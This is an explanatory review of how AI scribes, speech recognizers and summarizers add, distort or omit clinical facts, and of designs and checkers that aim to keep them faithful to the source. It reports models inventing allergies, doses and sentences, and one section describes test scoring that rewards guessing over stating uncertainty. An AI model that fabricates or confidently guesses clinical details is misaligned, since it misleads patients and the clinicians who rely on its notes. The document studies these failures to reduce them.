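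Large models usually keep an unusual value when they only have to restate a short text. The remaining danger is hard to judge from averages, because a loss of 0.05 points could come from many trivial slips or from a few changed doses.

Learned word patterns can also cause errors when no fact is in dispute. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers summaries of reports on thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side of the body, and 31% named the wrong vessel as reopened. The researchers suggest that the reports repeat sides and vessel names so often that the models combine them incorrectly. "Left" and "right" fit equally well into almost any such sentence, so choosing the correct one depends on close attention to the source.

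Something similar may have happened in Fox and colleagues' census of three commercial scribes. One scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Cetirizine is probably much more common in medical text, which may explain the substitution. But the scribe worked from audio, so the cause may instead have been a speech recognition error, and the finished note doesn't show which it was.

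### Headings that the source can't fill

A clinical note has standard headings, such as medication, allergies, examination and plan. Most of the notes a model learns from have something under each heading. After writing "Allergies:", the model is therefore likely to continue with an allergy or "none known", and much less likely to write that the answer was inaudible.

Many errors in the census fit this explanation, including the invented names and the physical examinations recorded for telephone calls. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the products flagged a gap instead of filling it, so it is unclear how common gap-filling is. Gap-filling may also explain the follow-up appointments that GPT-4 invented in the emergency summaries studied by Williams and colleagues, since discharge summaries usually mention follow-up.

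A standard form can also lead a scribe to record something a person really said as the wrong kind of information. One scribe in the census listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the clinic's own measurements, as an impossible 13.7°C. Another note turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions. A medication list has an obvious place for a prescription but not for an undecided choice. In a third case, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded this as advice given at the current visit.

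Clinicians may welcome such changes. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked a simulated patient, "could you hear any voices". The scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations", and the clinician praised this as a good interpretation. The phrase is standard and the change is fairly harmless in this case, but the researchers point out that it may imply a more explicit assessment than the clinician made. The interpreter who reworded a question in a dementia assessment created a similar problem.

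An AI can leave something out because the note's format has no place for it. All 53 of the census's findings of a missing diagnosis came from Scribe A. The researchers attribute these omissions to the product's general format because they occurred with both note templates, 30 times with one and 23 with the other. The two templates had almost the same overall error rate (0.45 and 0.46 findings per note).

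Giving a summary too much space may have the same effect as an empty heading. *MaxIM* (2026) gives a mathematical argument about summarizers that are rewarded only for how well their summaries predict some target. If a summary can be K word pieces long, each chosen from a vocabulary of size |V|, it can carry up to K log |V| of information. When the target contains far less information than that, many different summaries receive the same reward, and the model tends to fill the spare room with fluent text that often accompanies the target in its training data.

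For example, if the reward depended only on whether a summary of up to 100 words mentioned the woman's kidney test, the model might add the usual advice about drinking plenty of water. It would get the same reward whether or not the doctor had given that advice. The argument relies on simplifying assumptions and doesn't show how often models do this in practice.

### Leaving things out to save space

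*For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that deciding what a clinical note can omit requires judgement. The doctor's text isn't ranked by importance, so a model has to infer what matters from its instructions and from what summaries in its training data usually kept. It can therefore omit a detail that is rarely important but matters greatly to one patient.

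*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a case in which a doctor's discharge instructions told a patient to stop taking atenolol because the hospital had started metoprolol instead. One model's version left out every change to the patient's medication. Another model, trained with more detailed instructions, mentioned the new metoprolol but didn't tell the patient to stop the atenolol. What it said about metoprolol was true, but the omission could endanger the patient, who might take both drugs together when each slows the heart.

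Shortening also removes words such as "probably", "unless" and "about", which often seem dispensable. A summary that reduces a chart's "no bleeding seen, but the scan was blurred" to "no bleeding" is much more certain than the chart. AI summaries of scientific papers can similarly overgeneralize. In the census, a patient recalled a diabetes test result of about 7.7%. One scribe recorded 7.0%, so the note had the wrong figure and no sign that it was approximate.

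Combining sentences adds another risk, because the model may attribute an action to the wrong person or attach a condition to the wrong instruction. *FEQA* (2020) found that models made factual errors more often when their summary sentences copied less of the source.

*When Less is More* (2026) tested how much information survives different degrees of compression. One model, the compressor, reduced a text to a small set of numerical codes, and a second model tried to reconstruct the text from them. The researchers then asked whether the reconstruction kept false facts from the source, such as Einstein's birth in France, and details of wording, such as who did what to whom or what an exception applied to. The table gives the accuracy for Qwen3 compressors with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (values set in training).

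| Compression | False facts kept: 4 billion | False facts kept: 32 billion | Details of wording: 4 billion | Details of wording: 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 84% | 74% | 83% | 69% |
| 16 times | 83% | 67% | 83% | 66% |
| 64 times | 62% | 52% | 44% | 31% |

Compressing the text by a factor of 16 instead of 4 made almost no difference to the smaller model's results, but compressing it by a factor of 64 made them much worse. The larger model did worse at all three levels, often replacing details with more typical ones, such as changing a white strawberry to a red one.

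This result doesn't mean hospitals should prefer small models. An ordinary summarizer produces readable text and can refer back to the source as it writes, whereas the second model here had only the codes. In the test by Kochelka and colleagues, which was closer to ordinary restating, larger models were generally more faithful.

Models may also be less faithful to longer sources, such as hospital charts, which can contain thousands of facts. Kochelka and colleagues found that faithfulness generally fell as the number of facts in a list rose, even though no list had more than nine.

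Length may matter less when the model doesn't have to cut anything. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 converted 1,618 doctors' notes, averaging about 6,400 characters, into a standard format. A detailed review of 20 of them found no loss of clinical content, but with a sample that small, as many as 14% of all the notes could have lost some.

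### Speech recognition that invents sentences

An AI scribe usually summarizes a transcript, so if the transcript is wrong, a faithful summary can still record something nobody said. The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people.

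Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses. It chooses probable words one after another, and during a pause the audio does little to constrain the choice. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), 4 of 16 transcribed conversations contained invented sentences. Where one woman described her mother's death, the transcript included the invented sentence "My wife, whom I loved so much", in German. Another ended with a subtitle credit, probably learned from the video captions in Whisper's training data.

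Later researchers have tested recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. In a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues, the large-v3 version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 86.9% on a different set of recordings and fell to 27.3% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations.

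Speech recognizers other than Whisper also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, reports that Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. A new system designed to recognize uncertain audio wrote text for 4.5% of them. Developers have also trained some newer recognizers on Whisper's transcripts, which may pass on its tendency to invent text.

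Rates should be far lower than these in a consultation, where most of the recording is speech. But consultations do have silences, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest or a patient starts to cry. An invented "I've been taking aspirin" in the transcript would look like any other sentence to the model that writes the note.

Background speech can cause similar errors. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* describes 68 AI-written notes from an orthopaedic office, six of which had serious inaccuracies. In five, the AI had put unrelated background words or fragments of conversation into important sections. The sixth repeatedly included a three-word phrase that nobody had spoken.

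### Mistakes in the source

A faithful model passes on any mistake in its source, while a model that corrects mistakes may do so without the reader knowing.

*LLMs Are Zero-Shot Context-Aware Simultaneous Translators* (2024) gives an example of a useful correction. A speech recognizer had turned "Hezbollah" into "his bala". An older translation system, NLLB-200, carried the error into German, whereas Llama 3 restored the right name. But Llama 3 did this by choosing the more plausible reading, and a model that does so could also replace a correct 2.5 mg of apixaban with 5 mg. A model often can't tell from the text alone whether an unusual dose is a typing mistake or deliberate.

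Models can also repeat what they are given too readily. For *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took clinical trials that compared treatments and replaced the treatment's name throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, what the trials showed. The models' answers overwhelmingly followed the altered evidence, even when it reported benefits from heroin. Without the evidence, the models more often answered that the effect was uncertain.

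Some of the models' written reasoning referred to the absurdity. One model wrote that a "SIM card" might be some kind of flat, possibly absorbable material. Even when the researchers encouraged scepticism, the models answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the altered evidence than for the original. Drawing a conclusion from trials goes beyond restating a page, but a model that accepts heroin as a treatment seems likely to pass on a mistyped dose too.

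Neither correcting errors nor copying them is right for every mistake. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes* reports that GPT-4 corrected about five grammatical errors per note, which few doctors would object to. It also warns that language models can't establish whether information copied from an earlier note is still accurate. For a doubtful dose, it is safer to pass on what the doctor wrote and openly raise the doubt, as human interpreters are expected to do. A strict restriction to restating could discourage a model from raising the doubt, because doing so adds to the source.

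A model may also treat part of a source as an instruction and act on it instead of translating it.

### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

A well-known argument holds that language models are bound to hallucinate, whatever the quality of their training data. If it applied to restating, no restriction could prevent additions and distortions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the most developed version. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of recognizing one, and prove that, roughly:

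rate of errors in what a model writes ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging whether statements are valid

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't judge them without having seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a *base model*, which has not yet had post-training, will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a system could answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

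The woman's dose of apixaban is as unpredictable as a birthday, but it is written in the source. A model only has to compare "once a day" with the source to recognize it as wrong, and it can learn to make such comparisons from other texts. The theorem also covers models that receive a prompt, but its lower bound on errors is close to zero if the model compares accurately.

Related theories don't change this conclusion. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that, in an idealized setting, a model with limited memory for random facts does best by being confident about some false ones. But a summarizer doesn't need to have memorized the woman's dose. *Innovation* (2026) analyses an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, in which a model has no prompt and a statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the range of documents that the training data came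 from. By that definition, even a correct summary of a new patient's chart could count as a hallucination.

A model can make mistakes even when the answer is in its input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, which DeepSeek-R1 reaches by spelling the word out letter by letter before answering, so the cause was probably a weakness of the model. A better model may therefore avoid many such errors, but searching for more information wouldn't help, because the input already had everything needed to answer.

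Another part of their argument applies more directly to clinical notes. Most tests of AI give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. Training models to do well on such tests may encourage them to guess. If the source doesn't mention allergies, "none known" is a good guess because most patients have none, but it is unfaithful to the source.

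Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the test's instructions. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. A similar penalty could make AI scribes less likely to invent allergies.

It would do less for omissions. The theory defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so leaving the woman's blood test out of a summary doesn't count as one. Kalai and colleagues even list omitting details among the ways a model can signal uncertainty. That may be sensible when a chatbot answers a history question, but a patient who receives a shorter summary has no way to know that a line is missing or that the model was uncertain about it.

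## Whether stricter instructions and source-bound designs reduce errors

The loosest way for a developer or hospital to restrict an AI to restating its source is to ask it to be accurate. Stricter options are to forbid outside information, change how the model chooses its words, check each draft against the source, or allow only sentences copied from it. Limiting a product to one task isn't enough to prevent errors, since the translation-only software in Seattle still garbled instructions.

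### Asking for accuracy

Asking a model for accuracy can make its summaries worse. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They tried three prompts on the abstracts. One asked for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

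They then looked for conclusions broader than those in the original. A summary might turn a finding about the people in a study into a claim about people in general, change the past tense to the present, or turn a result into a recommendation. In one trial, a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", although the conclusion it was summarizing covered only those 26 weeks and didn't mention safety.

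The table shows how often four models introduced a broader conclusion when summarizing 100 abstracts from medical journals in March 2025.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy instruction as with the simple request (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3), though Claude was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant tends to make them think of one, but they didn't test this.

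*Temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word, also mattered. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, where a model almost always picks the most probable word, than at 0.7. Many chat products don't let users change this setting, so a nurse using one may be unable to lower it.

These percentages count summaries with broader conclusions than the papers they summarize, so they aren't hallucination rates. Even changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts, though few doctors would call that an error in a summary of a paper. The same change could matter more in a patient's chart, because "had chest pain" and "has chest pain" call for different responses. The errors are avoidable, since experts' summaries of full articles for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of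 a broader conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

An instruction may work better if it names a specific action. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, for example, that developers have models report results in the past tense. For the woman going home with apixaban, "copy every dose and every 'do not' exactly" is more specific than "be accurate". The prompt and workflow affected the number of hallucinations in the notes that Asgari and colleagues tested.

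### Forbidding outside information

Two public tests require models to use only a supplied text. One is a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. It relaunched the leaderboard in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles, some medical and some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt forbids models to infer anything or use their internal knowledge when they summarize an article. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

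Among models that summarized at least 95% of the articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. More capable models are therefore not necessarily more faithful. Rates also tended to be higher for longer and more complex articles, which is a concern for hospital charts because they are often long and complex.

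The detection model can be wrong too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper by Vectara's researchers, discusses limitations in current detection methods and introduces an LLM judge that uses human-annotated hallucinations.

The other test, Google's FACTS Grounding, gives a model a document and a request to answer from that document alone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports December 2025 scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The remaining 26% to 31% were not all unsupported claims. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test, the judges also failed any response that didn't properly address the request, even if it was accurate.

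Both sets of results are about a year old, and developers have since replaced most of these models. Neither test ran the same models without the restriction, so the results don't show how many errors it prevented.

Medical summaries written under the same instruction still contained many unsupported claims. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts prohibited anything that wasn't in the trial record and required the models to acknowledge missing data instead of inferring it. An annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness).

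The models did worst on unsupported claims, with an average score of 1.55, so at least 45% of the summaries must have received the lowest score. The next-lowest average was 2.29, for the accuracy of numbers. Only one annotator scored the summaries, so it is hard to know whether other reviewers would have been as strict. But GPT-4 also added information to many of the San Francisco emergency summaries despite a similar instruction.

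### Supplying every fact the text needs

Models do much better when the source contains all the information they need. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write 45 letters asking American insurers to approve a treatment for invented patients. The prompt supplied the diagnosis and its code, the requested drug and dose, and every earlier treatment with its dose, duration and outcome.

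Awan and Raza found no clinical hallucinations in the 135 letters. All three models almost always reproduced the drug names, doses and diagnostic codes correctly. This is some of the most favourable evidence about AI-written clinical text, especially as the prompt did not restrict the models to the supplied facts. It also fits the explanation that models often invent details to fill empty headings.

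Awan and Raza compared every drug, dose, clinical value and trial citation with the source in only five of the 135 letters, so the evidence is weaker than the sample size implies. As many as 45% of all the letters could have contained a hallucination if only those five count as reliable evidence, or about 2% if the checks on all 135 missed nothing. Software also compared the main clinical facts in every letter with the source, so the true upper limit is probably between these two figures.

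The definition of hallucination was also narrower than "anything not in the source". About half of the letters by Claude and Gemini included billing codes for the treatment. The prompt supplied diagnostic codes but apparently no billing codes, so the models must have produced these from their training. Such additions, even if correct, may be acceptable in a letter meant to persuade an insurer, but a restate-only restriction is supposed to exclude them.

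Awan and Raza caution that real records are often incomplete and that the risk of fabricated details is probably higher when a model has to fill gaps. A hospital could therefore have software check for missing facts before the model starts writing. If the allergy field is empty, the software could ask the clinician or print "not recorded" itself.

### Giving the source more weight

*Context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues proposed in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), makes the source count for more in the calculation of each word. Before a model turns its preferences into probabilities, it gives every possible next word a raw score, called a *logit*. Context-aware decoding calculates these scores twice, once with the source and once without it, and combines them:

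new score = (1 + α) × logit with the source − α × logit without the source

The developer chooses α. When α is 0, the model works as usual. Higher values raise the scores of words that the source made more likely and lower the scores of words it made less likely.

Suppose the woman's page correctly lists 2.5 mg of apixaban, but training makes the model more likely to write the more common 5 mg. This table uses invented scores and an α of 0.5.

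| Next word | Logit with the page | Logit without the page | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 × 3.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 3.4 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 3.6 |

Without the adjustment, the model would favour 5 mg, which scores 3.4 against 3.0 for 2.5 mg. The adjustment puts 2.5 mg ahead because the page raised its score by 2 points and the score for 5 mg by only 0.4, and the formula adds more to the score that rose more. If these were the only two candidates and the temperature were 1, the chance of the correct dose would rise from 40% to 60%. Setting α to 1 would raise it to 77%.

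Shi and colleagues tested the method mainly on news summaries and on questions where the text conflicted with what a model had learned. It raised scores on automatic measures of factual accuracy by 14.3% for summaries written by Meta's LLaMA. Those measures are imperfect, and the model is several generations old.

The method works best when the model's learned knowledge would otherwise override the source. It helps less when the source contains both candidate doses. If the page also lists 5 mg of bisoprolol, a heart drug, the page makes both "2.5" and "5" more likely, and the formula has no separate way to match each dose to its drug. The method can also make the model more likely to repeat a typing mistake, because it gives extra weight to whatever the doctor typed. It only adjusts the choice of the next word, so it doesn't require the summary to mention the blood test.

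The method also roughly doubles the computation for each word. It needs access to the model's scores, so the product's developer would have to build it in, and a nurse couldn't add it by typing a request.

### Checking and correcting a draft

Another approach lets the model write a draft, then compares the draft with the source and rewrites whatever fails. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, divide this work into stages:

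1. Software shortens the source by keeping the sentences it scores as most important.
2. A language model drafts a summary from the shortened source.
3. A checker flags any sentence that the full source doesn't support. It also flags sentences that the model wrote while giving little weight to the source, according to the model's internal calculations.
4. The model rewrites the flagged sentences.
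5. The checking and rewriting repeat until they produce little change or reach a fixed limit.

In a survey, 23 people compared ordinary drafts with the corrected versions in three cases. They rated the severity of hallucinations from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). The average fell from 3.7 to 1.9 in a psychiatric case, from 3.9 to 2.1 in a heart and lung case, and from 4.1 to 2.0 in a cancer case.

These are large improvements, but every draft in the survey already contained hallucinations. The survey therefore shows that the workflow can repair a bad draft, but it does not measure how much the workflow improves a typical one. At most eight of the 23 raters were medical doctors.

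A broader test found much smaller gains. An LLM judge rated summaries of hospital records and consultations on a similar scale. On hospital records, the average hallucination score was 1.88 for AgenticSum and 2.11 for Llama 3.2 3B. On consultations, the averages were 2.08 and 2.20, respectively. Another system, ConTextual, scored higher than AgenticSum for factual consistency on both.

The first stage is the weakest part of the design. The rewriting step receives only the shortened source, so it can't restore the line about the blood test if the software has discarded it. The published formula for choosing sentences also looks wrong. It averages the weights that the model assigns between the words in a sentence, but in a standard model the weights for each word add up to 1, so every sentence would receive the same score. Either the software uses a different formula or its choice of sentences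 is close to arbitrary. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that the workflow doesn't address subtle omissions.

A checker can use fixed rules instead of a language model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025), software breaks a summary and the patient's record into single statements, then compares them using rules for numbers, negation and time. In a test on 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the checker had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. Fixed rules give the same verdict every time, and people can inspect them. But those figures measure the accuracy of the checker's verdicts, not the faithfulness of a corrected summary, and a person or another program still has to correct errors such as a wrong dose.

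The same paper cites a much larger improvement from CHECK, a system that compares models' answers with specially built clinical databases. CHECK reduced the hallucination rate from 31% to 0.3% on questions about clinical trials. A question about a published trial may have one answer that developers can store in advance, but there are no stored answers for a new patient's chart, so a checker has to work from the chart itself.

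Giving a model more background information seems to help very little. Williams repeated the trial summaries with ten research abstracts added to each prompt. Software chose the abstracts partly with a *knowledge graph*, a database that links papers through the drugs and diseases they mention. The models still had to take facts only from the trial record.

A small language model then estimated *entailment*, the probability that the trial record supported each sentence. The average rose by only 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of sentences scoring above 0.5 rose by 1.3 percentage points. The change was statistically significant because the study compared 1,800 pairs of summaries, but a reader would be unlikely to notice it.

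It is also unclear whether the added abstracts reduced unsupported claims. In the original summaries, entailment scores barely correlated with the annotator's ratings for such claims (−0.06). Extra abstracts may even work against a restate-only restriction, because they contain true statements about a treatment that are missing from the source. If the nurse's AI received research on apixaban along with the doctor's page, it would have more material for advice that the doctor didn't give.

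### Copying whole sentences

The strictest limit on wording is to allow only sentences copied from the source. This prevents a model from inventing a sentence or changing a dose, but a copied sentence can mean something different out of context.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2023), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 news summaries produced by 16 systems that select text from the source. They found at least one of five problems in 30% of the summaries. The table illustrates each problem with invented discharge instructions.

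| Problem | Summary, copied word for word | Sentence left out |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun refers to the wrong thing | "Your new tablets are apixaban. Stop taking them today." | "Your old tablets were warfarin." (between the two) |
| A pronoun refers to nothing | "Stop taking them today." | "Your old tablets were warfarin." (before it) |
| A linking word joins the wrong sentences | "Take apixaban for now. Then you can stop." | "The clinic will call when treatment is complete." (between the two) |
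| Part of a connected passage is missing | "There are two warning signs. One is black stools." | "The other is vomiting blood." (after them) |
| The selection is misleading in another way | "The first scan showed no bleeding." | "The second scan showed a small bleed." (after it) |

In the first example, every word comes from the doctor, but the woman would stop the drug that protects her from a stroke. A checker that looked up each sentence separately would find both in the source. The missing sentence would usually be classed as an omission, but leaving it out distorts what the doctor said.

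The 30% figure may not apply to clinical text. News articles often use pronouns and linking words, whereas the doctor's page for the woman is mostly a list of instructions that make sense on their own. Current language models may also be better than those 16 systems at choosing sentences that belong together. A hospital could reduce the risk further by copying whole paragraphs or writing instructions that repeat the name of the drug, though either would make the summary longer.

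### Linking each claim to a passage

A less restrictive design lets the model write its own sentences but attaches a source passage to each one. This could work for the Spanish summary, which the model can't produce by copying English text. The woman's nurse could select the line about ibuprofen and see the English instruction it came from, though the nurse would still need someone who reads Spanish to compare the two.

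A link is useful only if the linked passage supports the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four search engines that answered questions with citations. On average, only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are now more than three years old, and they searched the open web, which is much harder than linking to one page of instructions. But the study shows that a model can produce links that don't support its claims.

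Having a model select source passages before it writes may help. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had a model first select short passages, then write each sentence from the passages chosen for it. The resulting citations were shorter than those from other methods, and people needed less time to check the text against them.

Even a correct link can mislead. If the scribes that recorded the rejected thumb splint had linked it to the clinician's first suggestion, the error would have looked well supported. Omitted information has no sentence in the summary to attach a link to. Software could mark the parts of the source that no sentence uses, but for a short summary of a long chart, it would mark most of the chart.

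### What stricter limits cost

A model can avoid unsupported claims by writing less, and both public tests account for this. Vectara lets models decline a passage that is unreadable or insufficient, and calculates hallucination rates only from the passages they summarize. A model that declined the hardest passages could therefore appear more faithful, so Vectara also publishes how many passages each model summarized. Google DeepMind fails responses that don't address the request. A hospital comparing products would also need to see omissions, as well as additions and distortions.

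Some evidence suggests that stricter limits don't have to make summaries less complete. In the test of AgenticSum on whole collections, its summaries scored slightly higher for completeness than those by Llama 3.2 3B (3.4 vs. 3.3 out of 5 on hospital records and 3.3 vs. 3.1 on consultations).

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries with Large Language Models* (2024), Hegselmann and colleagues trained Llama 2 on summaries for patients from which they had removed unsupported statements. Hallucinations fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, while the model kept the relevant information. GPT-4's hallucinations fell from 0.70 to 0.40 per summary when its prompt included cleaned examples. Cleaned examples may teach a model more precisely what to leave out than an instruction forbidding unsupported statements does.

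The drawback may lie more in readability. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods for making summaries more faithful did more than increase copying from the source. The methods were not consistently more faithful than controls that copied to the same degree. More copying may be harmless or even welcome for a doctor reading a colleague's note, but it leaves the doctor's vocabulary in place for a patient who needs plain language.

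Strict limits can also make a document less useful. Insurers normally expect an authorization letter to state how long the approval should last, but only 12 of Claude's 45 letters and none of those by GPT-4o or Gemini did. The prompt apparently gave no duration. Inventing one would have made a letter look more complete but made it less faithful, so Awan and Raza recommend having other software supply such details from administrative databases.

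*Beyond Literal Summarization* warns of a similar drawback in clinical notes, but its experiment changed the standard for judging notes, not the instructions for writing them, so it doesn't measure that drawback.

Strictness and usefulness conflict most directly in the nurse's request. A strict checker would delete "a medicine that thins your blood", and the woman might not understand what apixaban is for. The hospital could avoid this by having clinicians approve a short explanation of each common drug and adding it to the source. The AI could then include the explanation without going beyond the source.

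## Detecting added and altered claims

Even strict designs let some additions and distortions through, so a hospital also needs a way to find them. The standard method is to break the AI's output into small claims and compare each with the source. Software can do this in seconds, but it raises many false alarms and misses some errors that a careful reader would notice.

### Checking one claim at a time

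Suppose the AI first drafts this English summary of the doctor's page: "Take apixaban 5 mg once a day and do not take ibuprofen. You may take paracetamol for pain. Go to the emergency department if your stools turn black." A checker works through it in four steps:

1. It splits the summary into claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, it searches the source for the passages most likely to confirm or contradict it.
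3. It tests for entailment by asking whether the claim must be true if those passages are true.
4. It divides the number of supported claims by the total.

| Claim in the summary | Closest line in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Take apixaban 5 mg once a day | Take apixaban 5 mg twice a day | Contradicted |
| Do not take ibuprofen | The same | Supported |
| You may take paracetamol for pain | None | Not addressed |
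| Go to the emergency department if your stools turn black | The same | Supported |

The summary's support score is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Claims that the source contradicts are usually distortions, and claims that it doesn't address are usually additions.

The score depends on how finely the software splits the text. The splitting rules in *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI that explains discharge instructions, keep a drug's dose and frequency together as one claim, as the table does. The rules in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) are much finer, and split "There is a dense consolidation in the left lower lobe", a single lung finding, into five facts. Splitting the apixaban line the same way would give "take apixaban", "each dose is 5 mg" and "take it once a day", and the same faulty summary would then score 4 out of 6, or 67%.

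Two products' support scores are therefore comparable only if the same software split both texts into claims. The list of failed claims is more useful to a nurse than the percentage, because the percentage gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong visiting hour. The missing blood test doesn't affect the score.

Splitting can also create errors. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe a summary that listed several tests and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The software paired a heart ultrasound with an infection around the eye, which that test can't detect. A language model that splits a text might also silently correct it, for example by changing "once a day" to the more usual "twice a day". To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the model copy each claim word for word.

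### What the entailment test misses

The test works well for an invented drug or a changed dose, because the source either contains the same fact or doesn't. But it is reliable only if the checker searches the right text. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), software compared AI answers about patients with reference answers. Nearly all the facts that failed this comparison had support elsewhere in the patient's record, so the AI had not invented them.

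Developers also have to decide how much inference a checker should allow. Piya and Beheshti reject any claim that the source doesn't state explicitly and unambiguously. Other checkers accept some clinical inference, though this is disputed.

Other errors are harder to detect because each claim has some basis in the source:

- **Lost uncertainty.** A chart says "possible small bleed" and the summary says "small bleed". A lenient checker may accept the match, and the splitting step may itself drop a "possible" that the summary had kept. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) guards against this by telling its LLM judge that, in a fully accurate summary, "hedged findings stay hedged".
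- **Wrong timing.** A chart records that the woman took warfarin until March, and the summary says she takes warfarin. An old note that says "takes warfarin" appears to support the claim. Chung and colleagues gave their checker the date of every fact, but listing the facts by date instead of by relevance brought no clear benefit. They suspect that the model paid little attention to time.
- **Misleading order.** Suppose the woman's kidney function fell on Monday and she started apixaban on Thursday. A summary that reads "She started apixaban. Her kidney function fell." suggests that the drug harmed her kidneys. Both claims pass, because splitting the text discards their order.

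Splitting the text into claims helps catch one kind of error that a search for copied sentences misses. If the software replaces each pronoun with the noun it seems to refer to, it extracts the claim "Stop taking apixaban today" from "Your new tablets are apixaban. Stop taking them today." The source contradicts that claim.

### From questions to claims

Earlier methods scored a summary without listing its claims. QuestEval, which Scialom and colleagues published in 2021, generated questions from both the summary and the source, answered each question using the other text, and compared the answers. The question "How often should you take apixaban?" would expose the wrong frequency, but only if the software generated that question.

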